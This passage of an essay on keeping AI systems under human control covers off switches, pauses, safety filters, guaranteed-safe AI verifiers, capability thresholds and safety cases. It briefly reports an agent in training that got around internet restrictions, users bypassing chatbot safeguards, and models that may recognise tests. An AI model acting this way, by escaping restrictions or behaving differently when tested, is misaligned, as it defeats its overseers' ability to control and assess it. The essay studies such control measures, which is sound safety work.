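The length of the pauses matters too. In the invented example, a two-week pause delays every deadline by two weeks, but only if all developers pause. With a doubling time of 89 days, a response that starts today could finish in time only if all developers paused for at least 69 days.

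Stopping also means giving up more as people come to depend on AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October, up 62% from September. Reliance on agents thus kept growing after the pause announced in September, but the pause covered only the company's most capable models, so this growth does not show that anyone broke it.

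*AI timelines and points of no return*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, defines a "soft" point of no return as the point when people could still turn AI systems off in theory, but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". One participant objects that political will fluctuates and may return later, so its absence is not a point of no return in any ordinary sense.

The objection holds if the will to use a control is low only temporarily, because a control that people decline to use this year remains available next year. It fails if will stays low until something else removes the control. For example, a government that waits five years to order a shutdown may find that its hospitals can no longer operate without the systems it wants to turn off. The model would then need to include will as a state variable, with a rule for how it changes, and nobody has a reliable rule.

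### The case that AI is easier than climate or history

People who reject the comparison with epidemics and the climate have a strong argument. There is only one Earth, and nobody can rerun the last fifty years with different emissions. A trained model is a file. Its developers can copy it, start it from the same point thousands of times and change one thing between runs. METR tries each of its tasks six times with a new model, making about 1,000 runs that would take around a day if nothing broke. (In practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.)

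Researchers who test a model in a sealed environment can have a safe starting point, a good simulator and repeatable trials. They can let the model fail, study the failure and restore the earlier copy, which climate scientists and historians cannot do with the systems they study.

Developers can also record every number in a running model and every message an agent sends, whereas economists have to rely on samples. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could examine more than 70,000 messages and files. Records are rarely this complete when a society loses control of something.

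A model does nothing when its computers are off. If people can always stop it, and if a stopped model is acceptable, then every acceptable state is viable, as in Marín and Chaudhary's framework. Protecting the off switch is then enough, and there is no need to predict politics, measure time horizons or list the variables of a whole society. The incidents of 2026 fit this view fairly well, since people discovered them, intervened and changed their procedures. Humans also remain central to AI development, as OpenAI reports, so most of the work still depends on people who can refuse to do it.

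This argument is a strong reason to treat AI differently from the climate, and it is convincing for a single model before release. After release, it holds only if stopping the model is still possible and acceptable. Restoring an old copy of a model does not bring back the staff a company has dismissed or the skills they have lost. Copying also helps anyone who steals the weights, because the developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computers.

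Replaying a model in a test environment shows what it would do elsewhere only if it behaves the same way in both places. A complete record of the model's internal numbers does not show which of them matter for safety, just as a camera can film a block that a robot's safety filter does not account for.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will keep a working off switch and accept the losses that come with using it. Someone who expects both can reasonably think that the point of no return is far away even if AI improves very quickly, while someone who expects reliance, theft or competition to disable the switch should worry even if progress slows. Measurements of capability, which get most of the attention, cannot settle this disagreement.

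The table shows whether each condition holds, first for one model in a sealed test and then for human control over advanced AI as a whole.

| Condition | One model in a sealed test | Advanced AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has a definition | Met, if the testers choose one | Partly met: extinction is clear, but definitions of lesser and recoverable losses conflict |
| The dynamics are known | Partly met: testers can rerun the model, but not always predict it | Not met: plausible growth rates put the same deadline in the past or in the future |
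| Someone can read the state | Partly met: complete records, uncertain meaning | Partly met: some capabilities, up to the limit of the tests and often late |
| The controls are known | Met | Partly met: pauses work, but they are voluntary and becoming more expensive |
| Nobody is working against the controller | Unknown, if the model can recognise the test | Unknown: unauthorised action has occurred, but sustained strategic opposition remains unproven |
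| The problem is small enough | Not met for the exact state; learned summaries may help | Unknown: nobody has an agreed list of variables, though a short one may exist |

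## What can be guaranteed without the exact boundary

The hire-car driver doesn't know exactly where the point of no return is, because the car's brakes may manage anything from 4 to 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the driver can still avoid passing it by staying at least 50 m from the wall.

This guarantee needs S, an inner approximation of the viability kernel. For this car, S contains the states with d ≥ v²/8. The guarantee also needs a *fallback policy* that keeps the system in S whatever the unknowns turn out to be. Full braking does this for the car. If the car starts in S, a safety filter that brakes fully whenever another action might take the car out of S will keep it from ever hitting the wall. This holds whatever chooses the other actions, even a program designed to crash the car, as long as it can't bypass the filter.

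At 40 m, stopping is no longer guaranteed, but there is still a 75% chance that the car can stop, so the driver should brake.

Leaving S usually has no visible effect, so someone who has done it several times may make the opposite mistake and decide that the limit is too strict. This conclusion can be reasonable for brakes, because a car that stops within 40 m has shown that its brakes manage at least 5 m/s². It is not reasonable for a hostile truck driver, who may be holding back.

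Allowing for uncertain brakes means driving more slowly. Suppose the driver can see only 30 m ahead in fog and a wall could appear at any time. If the brakes are known to provide 8 m/s², the car can safely go at 21.9 m/s. With the uncertain brakes, it must keep to 15.5 m/s, so a kilometre takes 65 seconds instead of 46. If a test shows that the brakes provide at least 6 m/s², the distance needed to guarantee a stop from 20 m/s falls from 50 m to 33 m, and the driver can recover some of the lost time.

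### Building a system whose boundary is easy to find

Engineers can also reduce uncertainty about the boundary by changing the system. A speed limiter set to 10 m/s cuts the worst-case stopping distance from 50 m to 12.5 m. It also narrows the range of distances at which nobody knows whether the car can stop, from 25 m to about 6 m, even though the strength of the brakes is as uncertain as before.

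The table shows which of the six conditions from the aviation example each kind of measure helps to restore.

| Measure | Example for the car | Condition it helps to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict its actions | Put it on rails | A small enough problem, and a limit on what an opponent can do |
| Slow it down | Fit a speed limiter | A readable state, since a late or inaccurate reading matters less |
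| Keep a tested stop available | Test the brakes far from any wall | Known controls |
| Limit what it can change | Lock the brakes and sensors against tampering | Known dynamics, since past measurements stay valid |

No measure in the table defines failure, so somebody still has to decide what the system must never do. This is easier for a system that can do very little.

The same approach works for some AI agents. Suppose an agent pays bills from a prepaid account that holds $500. Only a person can top it up, and the bank refuses overdrafts. We then know that the agent can't lose more than $500, without having to predict the language model's behaviour. In the earlier example of an attacker who made four transfers of $4,800, the limit applied only to individual transfers. A $5,000 cap on the total would have stopped the second transfer.

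The cap also prevents the agent from paying a genuine $600 invoice. It protects only the money, since $20 might be enough to buy something dangerous.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of guarantee to much more capable AI. Their design has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. It supplies the dynamics and the permitted disturbances.
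- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, as the constraint set does.
- A *verifier* checks the AI against the specification, using the world model. It produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. The world model should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, allow for more than could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing everything people might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case, as a guaranteed kernel does.

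They argue that testing alone isn't enough. OpenAI's evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. On a scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, only the top three levels count as strong. Level 8 requires calculating how much the tests left uncovered, level 9 requires a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to check.

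A proof is only as good as the world model behind it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that checks the world model against events while the AI is running, and a trusted backup system that takes over if they don't match. The backup has to do more than switch the AI off, since a self-driving car with no controller is not safe. They also suggest authorising an AI for a limited period, so that the verifier has a shorter future to check. When the period ends, the AI shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

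*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper, and no advanced AI system yet has a guarantee of this kind. Its more modest examples look achievable sooner, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a permitted area.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work in this direction since 2024 through a programme that Dalrymple launched. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

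The plan has since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models improved so quickly that building specialised ones no longer seemed the best use of the money. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million meant for training models went to mathematical tools and software instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

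Starting there has a good precedent. In an earlier US defence research programme, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers. One of the test systems was a manned helicopter. But proofs took far more work as systems grew, and Ammann hopes that AI can do most of that work.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is due to end in late 2027, and its funding page gives 4 September 2026 as the opening date for the latest round of applications. Later projects may certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, for example in an energy system. This would be close to the arrangement for the car, but far weaker than a guarantee for an AI that can act anywhere.

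### Can a proof cover the physical world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed the absence of certain bugs, but not a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

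Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. Precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a good enough model, nobody could measure the starting state of a whole body. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

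Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, makes two further objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for existing verification tools. Adding a world model shifts the difficulty to showing that it matches reality. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong, but he still wants formal methods to be part of AI safety.

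Checking only a model's outputs avoids the objection about parameters but not the one about the world model. Ammann accepts part of this second objection. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably could exist only in a world that someone can model well enough. This second reply is less convincing, because an AI might know one way to cause a disaster without anyone knowing enough to rule out every way. People also might not be able to understand the AI's model of the world.

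A reader of Dickson's essay objected in a comment that the DNA proposal was much narrower than a full simulation of the body, since no such simulation is needed to stop a machine from making particular pathogens. This is true of one example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but Dickson's criticism applies to a broader example, which calls for a limit on the risk of harm from any given sequence.

A guarantee doesn't always need an accurate model. The driver needed only a lower limit on the brakes' strength and never learned the actual value. Similarly, a DNA synthesiser could be restricted to a list of sequences that biologists already consider harmless. This restriction would require no simulation of a human body, but it would rule out many useful new sequences. The critics are right that someone has to justify the list. For an AI that talks to millions of people, it is hard to think of a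 list that would be both safe and useful.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, even in principle. One of its arguments is a paradox about an AI that must follow every order literally. If someone orders it to disobey, it breaks that requirement whatever it does, because obeying the order is itself disobedience.

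This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but safety doesn't require it to. A lift that doesn't respond to contradictory instructions is still safe if it can't leave its shaft or fall down it, and to be safe, a driver only needs the car to respond to the brake pedal.

At the other extreme, *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) describes *delegated control*, in which the AI decides what is best for people and they are no longer in control. For instance, it might drive someone to the gym because they could use a workout. Yampolskiy concludes that every arrangement gives up some safety or some control. This is plausible for an AI that runs people's lives, but a filter that only vetoes dangerous actions leaves most decisions to people.

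Yampolskiy also cites *Rice's theorem*, which shows that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). A checker can avoid this problem by rejecting every program it can't prove safe. It will also reject some safe programs, just as the driver sometimes brakes earlier than necessary.

Yampolskiy accepts that developers could in theory design an AI they can verify, but he doubts they will. About 10,000 people attend a leading AI conference, and perhaps 100 of them go to the safety workshop. He reasons that even if each of those 100 is ten times as productive as other researchers, there is at most a 9% chance that the first general AI will have safety built in from the start. This is a rough guess about who will build that AI, so it doesn't strengthen the mathematical argument.

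He also cites a result that the simplest regulator that controls a system as well as possible must contain a model of that system. He argues that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. However, a safety limit only has to work well enough. For example, a fuse protects a house from a faulty kettle without containing a model of the kettle.

His argument is more persuasive for the case he concentrates on, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Such a system might remove its restrictions or find actions that nobody had listed, and then the proof that S was safe would no longer apply. He grants that a fixed noughts and crosses program is fully controllable. He leaves the cases in between to future work, and they include most of the restricted systems that people might want to build.

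A proof about a system also doesn't protect people from modified copies of it. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that someone could take an AI with proven safeguards, remove them and release the result. The guarantee for the car likewise covers only cars that still have the filter.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system can't be safe, trusted and general all at once. Under their strict definitions, a safe system never makes a false claim, and a general one always matches or exceeds human capability. Developers could keep safety and trust by accepting a system that sometimes does worse than people, for instance because it declines to answer.

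Yampolskiy would not accept even a very small risk, since he thinks partial safety is meaningless when humanity's survival is at stake. No guarantee that depends on physical measurements can meet that standard. He is right, though, that small risks matter when failure is permanent, because they add up over time.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers already set their own limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes their policies, which include tests for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which stricter rules apply.

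To justify treating everything below a threshold as a safe set, a developer would have to show that people can still prevent a disaster from every state below the threshold, and that the planned response will work once a model reaches the threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's response as a plan that the company's governance bodies review and approve. That may be sensible, but no one has yet tested it as a fallback.

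An alert threshold also needs a margin for the time the response takes. In the earlier invented example, people can no longer restore control once AI reaches a time horizon of 160 hours, and an effective response takes 365 days. If the horizon doubles every 122 days, it grows about eightfold during the response, so the alert threshold has to be 20 hours. If the company runs its tests only every 90 days, a model could cross the threshold just after a test, so the threshold has to be lowered to 12 hours. With the same tests and a doubling time of 89 days, the threshold has to be less than 5 hours.

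The inputs are invented, so these figures are only illustrative, but a real threshold needs the same calculation. Without an estimate of growth and a measured response time, nobody can say whether the threshold is early enough.

### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries outside AI have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

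The stage at which a model is assessed matters. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, but the agent that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September 2026 was still in training. That month, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training.

Before training, there is no finished model to test. One could try to predict the new model's behaviour from earlier models, but this requires knowing the dynamics, which nobody knows well. One could also argue from the surroundings, for example that the training computers have no internet connection and that staff have practised shutting them down. Engineers can check these claims by inspection, although the September incident shows that they can miss a way out.

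A safety case could therefore contain a true inner approximation, but something can be called a safety case without containing one. The table compares these arrangements with three that have clearer limits.

| Arrangement | Proof | Measured margin | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car kept 50 m from the wall | Yes, if the brakes manage at least 4 m/s² | Yes | Yes, if someone has tested the brakes |
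| Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor | Yes, under assumptions that they could only partly check in flight | Yes | Yes |
| Agent with a prepaid account | Yes, for money only | Yes, the balance | Yes, if the bank has shown that it refuses overdrafts |
| Capability threshold | No | Not established | Partly: companies have paused some work |
| Safety case before training | Possible for isolation, much harder for the model's behaviour | Only if the developer measures one | Only if the developer tests one |

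The 2026 pauses are the closest thing developers have to a tested fallback, but they were only partial. A developer could learn more by rehearsing a complete stop and timing it. If the stop took six weeks instead of a planned one week, the developer would have to lower its alert threshold by about 18%, assuming a doubling time of 122 days.
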